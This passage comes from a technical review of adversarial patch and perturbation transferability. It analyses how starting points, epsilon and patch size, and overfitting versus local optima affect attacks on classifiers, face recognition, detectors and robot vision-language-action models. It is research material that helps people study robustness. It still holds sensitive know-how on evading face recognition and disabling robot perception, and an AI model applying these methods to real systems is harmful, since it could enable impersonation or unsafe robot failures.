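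The random start raised the error rate on every surrogate but lowered it on every unseen model, by 0.5 to 9.7 points across the 20 combinations. These drops are larger relative to the damage the perturbations cause, because the error rates include mistakes the models make on clean images. Inception v3, for example, misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. Perturbations from its adversarially trained version raised its error rate to 36.4% with the plain step and 26.7% with the random start, so the random start removed about two thirds of the added error.

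Tramèr and colleagues attribute the white-box gain to sharp local bends in the loss near the original image, which training against one-step attacks had produced in the two adversarially trained models. These bends made the gradient at the original image a poor guide to where the loss rises further out, and a small random move takes the search away from them. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one even made the attack stronger, 64.8% to 58.3%.

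The randomised attack has a shorter gradient step as well as a random start, so its weaker transfer may not be due to the random start, although the paper says that the random step hinders transfer. Consider the pixels that the gradient step would raise. The plain attack raises each of them by 16. The randomised attack first moves half of them up by 8 and the other half down by 8, then raises them all by 8. Half end 16 higher and half end where they began, so the average rise is 8 instead of 16.

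Halving that movement could reduce transfer by itself. An experimenter could separate the two causes by comparing the randomised attack with a plain gradient step of 8 from the original image. If the plain half-step transferred just as badly, the random start would not be the cause. This problem is smaller for a search with hundreds of steps, because the later steps can undo the first random move. The result for single steps is therefore weak evidence about the starting points of patches.

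Changing the starting point moved white-box success and transfer in opposite directions for all five surrogates, so a start that helps on the surrogate can't be assumed to help on other models.

### A pattern borrowed from another network

*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) compared starting the search from noise with starting it from a pattern supplied by another network. The goal was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that should change the predicted label of any picture it is added to. The search used no pictures. It fed the pattern alone to a network and adjusted it to produce the strongest possible responses across the convolutional layers, in the hope that these would overwhelm the responses to a real photograph.

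The search normally began with random pixel values between −10 and 10, the whole range the budget allowed. For three networks, another search began with a finished pattern from VGG-F, a smaller network trained on the same images. The rates below are the percentage of 50,000 test images whose predicted label changed.

| Network | VGG-F's pattern, unchanged | Search from random noise | Search from VGG-F's pattern |
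|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 38.56 | 56.44 | 58.93 |
| VGG-16 | 39.31 | 47.10 | 49.47 |
| VGG-19 | 39.19 | 43.62 | 45.87 |

Starting from VGG-F's pattern instead of noise gained 2.25 to 2.49 points. Mopuri and Garg attribute this to the structure already in the pattern, which transfers to the deeper networks before any further optimisation. The pattern plays the same role as the pasted face, but here a search from noise did almost as well. A final advantage of 2.49 points is small for a pattern that changed almost 39% of GoogLeNet's labels at the outset.

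With 50,000 test images, a two-point difference is much larger than the choice of images would produce by chance. But the paper does not report how much the results vary between random starts, so the particular noise drawn could account for part of the gain. The rates in the last two columns are also white-box rates, since each search used the gradients of the network the pattern was tested on. It is unknown whether the borrowed start would help on another, unseen network.

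### Plain colours, noise and random seeds

*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl et al., 2022) compared five starting points for a patch meant to hide every object in an image from the object detector YOLOv3. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. It started as a black, white or grey square, as uniform random noise, or as noise drawn from a normal distribution around mid-grey.

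No starting point had a clear advantage. Patches started from normal noise reached their final strength sooner, so the rest of the work used that start. Saving time is a reasonable basis for the choice, but it doesn't show which start produces a stronger patch.

They also measured how much the results vary by chance. Ten runs used the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each run made 100 passes through 10,000 training photographs. They measured success as the average share of detections that disappeared, compared with the same picture carrying a plain white square instead of the patch. When averaged over the last five passes of each run, success differed by up to 3.75% between seeds. Within the last five passes of a single run, it varied by up to 2.15%.

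Besides the noise in the starting patch, a seed can control the order of the training photographs and the position of the patch in each one. The 3.75% therefore covers all of these sources of chance. It is still a useful yardstick, because a difference of two or three points between two starting images, with one run each, could easily come from the seeds.

The position of the patch during the search had a much larger effect. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that a patch made for the centre of the image removed 95% of detections there, but only about 18% after a shift of as little as one pixel. Patches moved at random during the search removed an average of 72.1% of detections.

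Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a pedestrian detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, they ran their method, TriPatch, with four random seeds on YOLOv5 and the INRIA set of pedestrian photographs. The four runs converged in the same way and reached comparable average precision. Yan and colleagues credit this stability to their objective, which attacks the detector's confidence, its box positions and its removal of duplicate boxes together, but they did not repeat the seed test with a simpler objective. Their objective may not be the reason, because seeds also made little difference on YOLOv3, where the objective was just to lower the detector's confidence that an object was present.

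None of these detector experiments measured how the starting point affects transfer. The YOLOv3 patches were tested only on YOLOv3. The pedestrian study has extensive transfer results elsewhere, but no unseen detector is named for its seed test. The stable white-box results don't imply that the patches transfer equally well. In the face experiment, two searches that both fooled ArcFace every time differed by 13 points on CosFace.

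The comparisons suggest that the content of the starting image matters more than simply changing it. The clear gain in transfer came from a start with features that several models already shared. Black, white, grey and random noise have no such features, and choosing between them made little difference, at least on the surrogate. These results come from different tasks, and no experiment tests both kinds of start side by side on unseen models.

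### Learning where to start

If a starting point with transferable content helps, an attacker could try to compute one. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces BETAK, a method based on this idea. It applies to perturbations of whole images.

BETAK needs at least one extra model besides the surrogate. The attacker knows the weights of these extra models, which stand in for the unseen ones, and the paper calls them pseudo-victims. Write $\delta$ for the starting perturbation and $\phi_K(\delta)$ for the perturbation that comes out after $K$ ordinary steps on the surrogate. BETAK looks for the start that solves

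$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\phi_K(\delta)),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on pseudo-victim $n$. The problem has two levels because one search, on the surrogate, sits inside another search for the best place to begin it.

One round works as follows.

1. Begin at the current start $\delta$ and take $K$ steps on the surrogate, keeping a record of each step.
2. Measure the loss of the results on the pseudo-victims.
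3. Work backwards through the recorded steps to find how a small change in $\delta$ would have changed that loss.
4. Move $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss, clip it to the budget, and begin the next round.

The third step would not work with the usual sign update. Gradients of 0.30 and 0.31 both have sign +1, so the sign does not respond to small changes and no information about $\delta$ would pass back through it. BETAK therefore uses the gradient itself in the inner search. It also cuts the recorded sequence short at the step with the worst result on the pseudo-victims, which saves computation and supports the paper's proof that the method converges.

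The main experiment used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2 as the pseudo-victims, and ten rounds of ten steps each, with an epsilon of 8. Across 5,000 images, BETAK beat the best comparable method (an iterative attack combined with the BPA technique) on all seven models that neither search had used. The gains in success rate ranged from 3.98 percentage points on DenseNet (70.70% to 74.68%) to 9.96 on PNASNet (32.52% to 42.48%).

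The 53.41% increase reported in the abstract, against one adversarially trained model, is relative. It comes from another version of the attack, whose success rate against that model rose from 18.20% to 27.92%, a gain of 9.72 percentage points.

These improvements are real, but they can't be credited to the starting point alone, because BETAK also takes gradients from two models that the competing attack never uses. Its gains on those two models were 17.98 and 14.96 points, as expected, since the search had their weights. Some of that benefit presumably carried over to the seven unseen models, three of which are adversarially trained versions of the same two architectures.

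An experiment with different pseudo-victims supports this explanation. When Inception v3 was the only pseudo-victim, the gains on the seven unseen models were 1.68 to 4.34 points. With only Inception-ResNet v2, they were 3.88 to 9.42 points, nearly as high as with both. If the benefit came only from having an optimised start, the choice of pseudo-victim should not matter this much.

The settings also make it hard to distinguish a start from a finished perturbation. Each round can move a pixel of $\delta$ by 1.6, so ten rounds can move it by 16, the full width of the allowed range from −8 to 8. By the last round, the start may already be a strong perturbation for the pseudo-victims, with the ten steps on ResNet-50 only refining it. A fair test of learned starts would compare BETAK with an ordinary attack on all three models at once, using the same amount of computation.

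### Starting the momentum instead of the image

A search with momentum has a second starting value, the running total of past gradients. The loop described earlier sets this total to zero before the first step, so the first gradient alone decides the first move. In global momentum initialisation (GIMI), the attacker runs some preliminary iterations, throws away the image they produced and keeps the running total. The real search then begins from the original image with that total.

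In the earlier worked example, a pixel started at 120 and received a gradient of +0.3, so it moved up to 126. Suppose the preliminary iterations had left a running total of −0.5. Adding +0.3 would give −0.2, so the pixel would move down to 114 instead, even though the starting image and the gradient are the same.

This makes it easier to compare starts fairly. The image does not change, so the clipping step allows the same range and both searches have the same space to explore. The preliminary iterations on the surrogate also add no information from other models. This avoids the two main complications of the face experiment and BETAK. The preliminary iterations do require extra computation, so a fair baseline would need the same total number of iterations.

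### The surrogate's own random seed

Neural networks also start training from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training images can end up with different weights if their seeds differ. In the two-peak illustration, retraining the surrogate from a new seed changes the curve itself, whereas changing the search's starting point only means choosing another value of $d$ on the same curve.

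This is why researchers treat a retrained network as a new model. When Tramèr and colleagues tested their defence on handwritten digits, they retrained the attacking models with different random seeds so that the defended networks were not tested on perturbations from the same models used to generate their training examples.

When a paper reports that its results are stable across seeds, the meaning depends on what changed between runs. A seed test on one fixed detector, like the ten runs on YOLOv3, varies only the search. If an experimenter retrains the surrogate for every run, the spread in transfer also includes differences between the surrogates. Measuring how much of that spread comes from the starting point then requires several searches on each trained surrogate.

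## What does a larger budget do to transfer?

The result of a search depends on its budget as well as its starting point. A larger budget gives the attacker more patches to choose from, which usually strengthens the attack on the surrogate but can weaken it on unseen models. Xiao and colleagues found that face impersonation transferred best at an epsilon of about 40 and less well above it. More recent experiments on other tasks mostly show transfer rising or barely changing as the budget grows, though in some the attacked model shared components with the surrogate.

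### Nested search spaces

Suppose search space $A$ lies entirely inside search space $B$, like two boxes around the same photograph with epsilons of 40 and 255. Let $S$ be the surrogate's score and $U$ the unseen model's score, where higher is better for the attacker. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the patches with the highest surrogate score in each space. Because $p_A$ is also available in $B$,

$$S(p_B) \ge S(p_A).$$

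The surrogate's best attainable score therefore can't fall as the budget grows. This guarantee doesn't extend to $U(p_A)$ and $U(p_B)$, because the search didn't use the unseen model to select either patch.

The best transfer available can't fall either, since every patch in $A$ is also in $B$. If $p_B$ transfers worse than $p_A$, the attacker has chosen a patch that scores higher on the surrogate over one that transfers better. This is an increase in what Yao and colleagues call the transferability error.

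The invented example with two peaks shows how this can make transfer rise and then fall. The surrogate had peaks of 3 at $d = 2$ and 5 at $d = 6$, and the unseen model had only the peak at $d = 2$. Suppose the original image is at $d = 0$ and the budget is the largest distance allowed from it.

| Budget | Surrogate's best point | Surrogate's score | Unseen model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
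| 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.89 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

As the budget grows, the surrogate's score never falls. Transfer rises to 3, stays there, and then collapses once the budget passes about 5.3. Beyond that budget, the slope of the second peak reaches higher than the first peak.

The table lists the best point in each space, but a local search may not reach it. A search that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops at 2 under any budget of 2 or more, so in this example getting stuck helps the attacker by keeping the search away from the bad peak.

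With thousands of pixels, the budget also changes the path of the search. In Xiao and colleagues' searches, each step moved a pixel by at most 1, so no pixel could change by more than 40 in the first 40 steps. Searches with epsilons of 40 and 255 would therefore be identical up to that point if they drew the same random transformations. After that, clipping limits some pixels in the search with an epsilon of 40 but not in the other, so the two patches and their gradients differ. The search with the larger budget may finish with a lower surrogate score, because the best score available to it is at least as high but the search may not find it.

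### The epsilon test on faces

Xiao and colleagues varied epsilon in the search that starts from the attacker's face. They used ArcFace as the surrogate, the eyeglass frame as the patch, and 200 pairs of LFW photographs for the test. On both unseen models, FaceNet and CosFace, impersonation success rose with epsilon to a peak near 40, then fell.

With 200 pairs, a success rate of 20 or 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The test is therefore too small to place the peak exactly at 40, and small differences in success rate between neighbouring values of epsilon could be noise. The overall shape is more convincing because it appeared on both unseen models.

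Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger search space, which lets the search find more effective patches against ArcFace. They attribute the fall to the patches overfitting ArcFace and getting trapped in poor local optima. The scores on ArcFace could help distinguish overfitting from poor local optima, but the graph shows only how well the patches transfer.

The white-box success rate could not have resolved this question either, because it was already 100% at an epsilon of 40 in the main LFW experiment.

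The curve covers impersonation only. The paper's appendix lists an epsilon of 255 for the dodging patches, although the main text gives 40 for all the pixel patches. At 255, the patches worked almost perfectly on their surrogates but transferred very unevenly. On CelebA-HQ, for example, patches made on CosFace dodged CosFace every time, FaceNet 49.25% of the time, and ArcFace 0.25% of the time (one photograph in 400).

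If dodging also has a best epsilon well below 255, some of this weak transfer is due to the budget. But the impersonation curve may be a poor guide to dodging, because overwriting the area around the eyes may be enough to help a dodger on any model, whatever the pattern. A curve for dodging would have shown whether its best epsilon is also well below 255.

### Larger patches on image classifiers

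Xiao and colleagues also varied the area of the patch, this time on ordinary image classifiers. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels, ten classes) and ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels, a thousand classes). The patch was a square in the centre of the image. Epsilon was 255, so only the area limited the search. For each of 1,000 images per dataset, the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

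The first table gives success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Patch | Share of image | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | MobileNetV2 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 53.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| 12 × 12 | 14% | 79.3 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 34.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 86.5 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 39.8 |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 88.8 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 23.7 | 50.9 |

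Only DenseNet-121 shows the rise and fall seen in the epsilon test. Its rate drops 6.7 points from the 16-pixel to the 24-pixel patch. This is more than three standard errors if we treat the two sizes as independent samples, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the drop. But the paper gives only one rate for each size, and repeating the search might have produced different rates.

The rates on the other three models were still rising at the largest size. The last increase more than doubled the patch area and raised the rate on VGG-16 by 11.1 points, but on MobileNetV2 by only 0.8. An attacker who saw only the surrogate's rate, which rose by 2.3 points, could not have predicted this difference or that the larger patches would transfer worse to a third unseen model.

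The largest budget allowed far better patches than the plain search found, since patches confined to the output of an image generator reached at least 98.1% on all four unseen models.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the larger patches helped only on the surrogate.

| Patch | Share of image | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 3% | 50.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
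| 60 × 60 | 7% | 89.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 80 × 80 | 13% | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 × 100 | 20% | 100.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 120 × 120 | 29% | 100.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

White-box success rose from about half of the images to all of them, while transfer never exceeded 12 images in 1,000. Even ResNet-50, a smaller network from the surrogate's family, gave the chosen label for at most seven images. These numbers are too low to show whether transfer rises or falls with area.

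The number of classes accounts for some of the difference between the datasets. A model that guessed at random would pick the chosen label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Real models don't guess evenly among the classes, but a rate of 10.1% on CIFAR-10 is still weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

### What a larger patch hides

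Area limits how many pixels the search can change, and epsilon limits how far each one can move from its original value. When epsilon is small, every pixel stays close to that value, so the picture keeps nearly all the evidence for the correct label. When epsilon is 255, the search can erase whatever lies under the patch, and a larger patch erases more. A 24 by 24 patch on a CIFAR-10 image leaves only a border four pixels wide.

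A patch that covers part of the picture removes the same evidence from every model, and this effect doesn't depend on the surrogate's gradients. A larger patch can therefore do more damage to unseen models even if its pattern has overfitted. This helps untargeted attacks directly, but it helps targeted attacks less, since hiding a dog does not make the picture look like a ship. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables include no results for a plain grey square of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 50.9% on VGG-16 comes from covering more of the picture.

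The nesting argument also depends on the kind of patch. If the attacker computes a new patch for each picture, the small patch's search space lies inside the large one's, because the search could leave the outer pixels unchanged. It rarely will, since a sign step moves almost every pixel in the mask by the same amount. A universal patch puts the same pixels on every picture, so it can't preserve what was underneath. The search spaces are then not nested, and even the best achievable score on the surrogate could fall as the patch grows.

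Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested the effect of patch size on YOLOv3, using square patches with sides from 20 to 140 pixels in steps of 20. They compared each patch with a white square of the same size, so that an object that went undetected merely because it was covered did not count as a success. Squares of other colours gave much the same results as white ones.

Patches with sides below 60 pixels never succeeded more than 50% of the time. Success exceeded 90% at 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, and larger patches added little. Given the result for the white square, this rise must come mostly from the pattern. But the test used only eight images and measured success only on YOLOv3 itself.

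The targeted patches in *IAP* showed a similar pattern on Swin Transformer Base, a classifier, again in a white-box test. The success rate was 72.2% when the patch covered 2% of the image, at least 90.7% from 4% upwards, and 99.4% at 14%. The larger patches were also harder to notice, apparently because the changes were spread over more pixels. Area and epsilon can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, and an experiment that varies one while leaving the other unlimited doesn't show how they trade off.

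A larger patch is also more likely to cover a spot the model is sensitive to. The evaluation protocol in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) would help study this effect, because it measures success at three patch sizes across a 112 by 112 grid of positions and then tests the same placements on a second model.

Of recent work, *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering more of the image. It attacks world action models, which control a robot by learning how the scene changes along with the robot's actions. When the patch grew from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image, about five more pixels on each side of a square, the robot's task completion rate fell from 65.60% to 3.85%. With random patches of the same two sizes, it fell only from 90.80% to 89.25%.

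A random patch still does some harm by covering part of the image. In the main test on the FastWAM model, a random patch over 6.54% of the image lowered task success from 97.65% to 81.45%, while the optimised patch lowered it to zero. The random patch mostly changed the model's visual features for the area it covered, whereas the optimised patch also disturbed the features for the rest of the scene. A median of 1.3% of the squared change in the final features lay outside the area corresponding to the random patch, compared with 79.4% for the optimised patch.

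The search used the same public visual encoder (the part that turns images into features) as the robot's model, so this is not strict transfer. A pattern that exploits a quirk of that encoder would still work against the robot's model, so a larger budget carries less risk of overfitting than it does with a separately trained model.

### Where transfer rises or stays flat

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested patch size on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On OpenVLA-OFT, a model not used to make the patches, robots completed 79.75% of tasks with a patch over 3% of the image and 61.50% with a patch over 5%. The larger patch transferred better, but without results for a random patch of each size, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from covering more of the view.

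Their theory suggests a reason why transfer might keep improving. Let $\Delta z$ be the change that a patch makes to the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ the change it makes to the unseen model's features. They assume that a linear map converts the surrogate's features into the unseen model's, apart from a limited error, and derive

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma\, \|\Delta z\|_2 - e.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and $e$ is the largest effect of the error. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 2, a change of 10 on the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 3 on the unseen model, and a change of 20 guarantees at least 8. So a patch that disturbs the surrogate more should also disturb the unseen model more.

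However, $e$ has to hold for every patch the attacker might use. A larger budget adds patches, so $e$ can rise but never fall. If it rose from 2 to 10 in the example, the change of 20 would guarantee nothing. In the paper's own measurements, the linear map also explained only about 65% of the variation in the unseen model's features.

The inequality covers the size of the change but not its direction. Almost any large disturbance can make a robot fail, but an impersonator has to reach one particular person's embedding. This could explain why transfer peaked in the face experiment but kept rising in the robot experiment. Testing this would require running targeted and untargeted attacks on the same models at each budget.

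Transfer also kept rising with epsilon on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) used public EEG encoders to attack private models. Averaged over 36 combinations of dataset, encoder, adaptation method and test protocol, accuracy fell from about 65.6% without an attack to 49.37%, 41.41% and 35.89% at epsilons of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 (not on the 0 to 255 pixel scale). The first doubling of the budget lowered accuracy by another 8.0 points and the second by another 5.5, so the returns were diminishing. This kind of transfer is easier than from ArcFace to FaceNet because the attacked models, like the world action models, were built on encoders that the attacker could use.

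For medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget had almost no effect on transfer. As epsilon increased from 2 to 32, the success rate on unseen models stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. The paper concludes that success and perturbation size are largely separate properties.

The white-box results suggest another explanation, which is that the attacks may not have used the larger budget. Their success on the convolutional surrogates stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, even though the budget grew sixteenfold. If they had used the extra budget, we would expect them to succeed on at least some of the remaining images. Perhaps their steps were too few or too small to reach the new limits, in which case the flat line is weak evidence about what a larger budget can do. An epsilon of 2 may also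 have been enough already for nearly every image on which these attacks could ever succeed.

Most research on ordinary image classifiers uses budgets too small to reveal a peak near 40. Wang and colleagues used 16 throughout their review, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports that recent work has moved down to 8 and even 4, because 16 has become relatively easy for strong attacks. Within this range, a larger budget seems to help. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested epsilons from 4 to 14 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At 8, 10 and 12, its improved attack beat the standard momentum attack at the next larger budget. The paper describes the improvement as equivalent to 2 more units of epsilon, which implies that the standard attack also gained from a larger epsilon. These values are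 not directly comparable with those for faces, though, because an epsilon of 16 over a whole photograph allows changes to many more pixels than an epsilon of 40 inside an eyeglass frame.

The best epsilon may also depend on the surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) related transfer to the surrogate's smoothness (how slowly its gradient changes from point to point) and its similarity to the unseen model. As epsilon grew, transfer success became more closely related to smoothness and less closely related to similarity.

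According to the paper, a small perturbation stays near the original image, so transfer depends mostly on whether the two models' gradients point in similar directions there. A larger perturbation moves further away, and the initial agreement stays useful only if the gradient doesn't change much along the way. The evidence consists of correlations across models, so it doesn't prove that smoothness causes the difference. But if the explanation is right, transfer from a smoother surrogate than ArcFace could have kept improving past 40, and transfer from a rougher one could have peaked earlier.

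## Is the search stuck at a local optimum, or has it overfitted its model?

Xiao and colleagues blame the weak transfer of their large-epsilon patches on both overfitting and poor local optima, in the same sentence. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* cites some earlier work that attributed weak transfer to overfitting, and other work that attributed it to the basic iterative attack settling in poor local optima.

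If the search is stuck at a poor local optimum, it has missed a patch that scores better on the surrogate, so restarts or a stronger optimiser might help. If it has overfitted, its patch scores very well on the surrogate for reasons that don't apply to other models, and a stronger optimiser could make transfer worse.

Xiao and colleagues refer to "local optima with unsatisfactory transferability", which makes two separate properties sound like one. Whether a point is a local optimum depends only on the surrogate, while whether it transfers depends on the unseen model. In the invented example with two peaks, the local optimum transferred perfectly and the global optimum did not transfer at all.

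### Scoring both patches on the surrogate

Take two patches from the same search space, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ transfers better. Let $S$ be a patch's score on the surrogate, $U$ its score on the unseen model, and $G = S - U$ the gap between them. Then

$$U(b) - U(a) = \underbrace{[S(b) - S(a)]}_{\text{gain on the surrogate}} + \underbrace{[G(a) - G(b)]}_{\text{reduction in the gap}}.$$

Suppose patch $a$ scores 4 on the surrogate and 1 on the unseen model. If patch $b$ scores 6 and 3, the gap between the two scores is 3 for both patches, so $b$'s whole improvement on the unseen model comes from its higher surrogate score. The search that returned $a$ missed a better optimum. If $b$ scores 3.5 and 3 instead, the surrogate ranks the two patches in the wrong order. Even a perfect optimiser would choose $a$ over $b$, which is what we'd expect from overfitting.

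The test is to score both patches on the surrogate with the same loss and images. The patches must also come from the same search space, because failing to find a patch that the budget rules out isn't a failure of the search.

Finding a single patch with a higher surrogate score proves that the search missed something, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The search may have missed the patch because it ran out of steps, not because it was stuck at a local optimum. An experimenter can check this by continuing the search from where it stopped, since a score that keeps rising means the search needed more steps.

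Both failures can happen at once. A patch may score well below the best possible on the surrogate model and still get most of its score from quirks of that model.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* uses a similar split, with the signs reversed because it minimises a risk. It divides the risk on unseen models into the risk on surrogate models plus a transferability gap, then proves an upper bound on each. The bound on the surrogate risk depends on the loss the attacker measured and the sharpness of the optimum, while the bound on the gap depends on how much the surrogate and unseen models differ in ways that matter to an attack.

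Standard learning theory does not need the second limit because it assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The paper argues that this assumption fails when, for example, the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the unseen model is a vision transformer. Better optimisation can therefore reduce the surrogate part of the risk without reducing the difference between the models.

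### What the face patches can tell us

In Xiao and colleagues' face verification experiments, the patches made on ArcFace and CosFace fooled their own surrogates 100% of the time, whichever image the search started from. The paper's text gives no loss values, so we can't tell which starting image led to the better surrogate score.

FaceNet is more informative because its white-box success rates stayed below 100%. With the eyeglass frame on CelebA-HQ, both starts fooled FaceNet 97.75% of the time, although the start from the chosen person's face transferred better. With the respirator, that start raised success on ArcFace from 19.00% to 37.00% and on CosFace from 19.50% to 27.00%. Success on FaceNet went from 87.00% to 86.00%, a difference of only four pairs out of 400 that could easily be chance. These results show no sign of a missed optimum. The better start seems to have made the patch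 less specific to FaceNet without making it more effective against FaceNet.

In identification, by contrast, starting from the chosen person's face raised white-box success in every combination. The largest rise, from 58.25% to 65.50%, was on FaceNet with the respirator on LFW. The search from the attacker's face may therefore have missed better patches for the surrogate too. Such improvements may be easier to see in identification because it is the harder task.

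Neither set of results shows whether the search is stuck at a local optimum or has overfitted its model. Both are success rates rather than losses, and the two starting points probably had different search spaces, because the printed algorithm clips around the starting image.

The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment avoids the problem with the search space. One search adjusted the patch's pixels directly, with an epsilon of 255, so any pattern was allowed. Another could only use patches from an image generator, and the pixel search could have returned any of those too.

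For the 24 by 24 patch, the generator search fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on all 1,000 images, while the pixel search fooled it on 888. If both searches used the same images and target classes, as the description implies, then a working patch existed for each of the 112 images on which the pixel search failed, so the pixel search clearly missed optima.

For the 8 by 8 patch, the order on the surrogate was reversed. The pixel search fooled ResNet-50 53.0% of the time and the generator search 46.2%, yet the generator search transferred better to three of the four unseen models. On Inception v3, it succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the pixel search. The pixel search therefore appears to have overfitted ResNet-50. Comparing the same two methods on the same surrogate can thus suggest either a local optimum or overfitting, depending on the size of the patch.

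### Ten random starts with stripes and chevrons

In a more recent experiment on faces, *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compares patterns from several surrogates within one small search space. Each pattern is made of stripes or chevrons and is meant to stop face recognition models from recognising anyone who wears it. The search could change only the colours, angle and width of the bands, so it had far fewer values to adjust than a search over pixels.

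The search started from a random pattern, blended it into selected regions of the face at 40% opacity, and measured how similar the model's embeddings of the altered photographs were to those of reference photographs. It then changed the pattern by gradient steps to reduce the average similarity. It stopped after 500 iterations, or earlier if 100 passed without an improvement, and kept the pattern that gave the lowest recognition accuracy.

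Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran this search ten times from random starts on each of four surrogate models to reduce the effect of local optima. Two of the models were IResNet-50 networks, one trained on real faces (IR50) and one on synthetic faces (IDF). The others were FaceNet and TransFace, a vision transformer. The table gives the recognition accuracy under the best chevron from each surrogate when the search could use any colours. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

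| Surrogate | IDF | FaceNet | IR50 | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDF | 0.507 | 0.090 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| FaceNet | 0.555 | 0.006 | 0.579 | 0.364 |
| IR50 | 0.683 | 0.152 | 0.644 | 0.785 |
| TransFace | 0.423 | 0.023 | 0.530 | 0.466 |

IR50's accuracy was 0.644 under the chevron found by searching on IR50 itself, but 0.530 under the one found on TransFace and 0.579 under the one found on FaceNet. The searches on IR50 and TransFace used the same kind of pattern with the same limits, so the search on IR50 could have returned the stronger TransFace chevron. It did not find it, despite having direct access to IR50's gradients.

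In 10 of the 16 cases in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' table, at least one pattern from another surrogate lowered a model's accuracy further than the model's own pattern did. That is more often than the "occasionally" in their text suggests. The cases cover stripes and chevrons, each with free and restricted colours, on four models. FaceNet was the only model whose own patterns were always the strongest against it.

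The strength of this evidence depends on what "best" means, which the paper doesn't define. If the table lists the pattern that did the most damage to its own surrogate, all ten searches on IR50 ended at a weaker pattern than the one from TransFace. But the paper's introduction describes choosing the pattern that most affects the other models. Under that rule, one of the nine unlisted IR50 patterns might have worked better on IR50 than the listed one.

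For a later test, Borsukiewicz and colleagues list a TransFace chevron with free colours that averaged 0.292 accuracy in the simulation, which used these same four models. The TransFace chevron in the table averages 0.361. Unless the two averages come from different photographs, the rule for choosing the table's patterns was not simply to take the lowest average over the four models. Whatever the rule was, at least the listed search on IR50 missed a stronger pattern.

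The search minimised average similarity, not accuracy. Suppose a model recognises a person whenever the similarity is above 0.30. One pattern lowers the similarity for four faces to 0.31 each, an average of 0.31, and the model still recognises all four. Another lowers it to 0.05 for two of the faces and leaves it at 0.65 for the other two, so the average is 0.35 but the model recognises only two. The search would move towards the first pattern, although the second is better at preventing recognition.

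The IR50 chevron may therefore have had the lower average similarity but the higher accuracy. In that case, the optimiser worked and the problem was the objective. The average similarity of both chevrons on IR50 would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only accuracy.

If the search fell short on its own objective, a local optimum is a plausible reason. Borsukiewicz and colleagues made ten near-copies of each optimised pattern with slightly different colours, widths and angles. On IR50, these changes altered accuracy by only about 0.005 on average, while the two chevrons differed by 0.114. The stronger chevron was therefore probably more than a small step away from where the search stopped. However, a flat region with little gradient would give the same result.

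In the earlier comparison of object detectors, patches from most other groups of detectors also damaged YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did. An optimum shared by two models may be easier to reach on one of them. A search on TransFace could follow TransFace's gradients to a pattern that also works on IR50, even if IR50's own gradients lead somewhere else.

### The same noise with a different objective

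The clearest evidence for overfitting comes from perturbations of whole images. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared attacks that use only the surrogate's final output with attacks that also use its intermediate layers. In one experiment, every search started from random noise and tried to make a classifier assign the image to a randomly chosen class. The searches ran for 200 iterations with no limit on epsilon, so neither the budget nor the type of starting image favoured either method.

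The baseline lowered the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class at the output of a ResNet-50. The alternative solved

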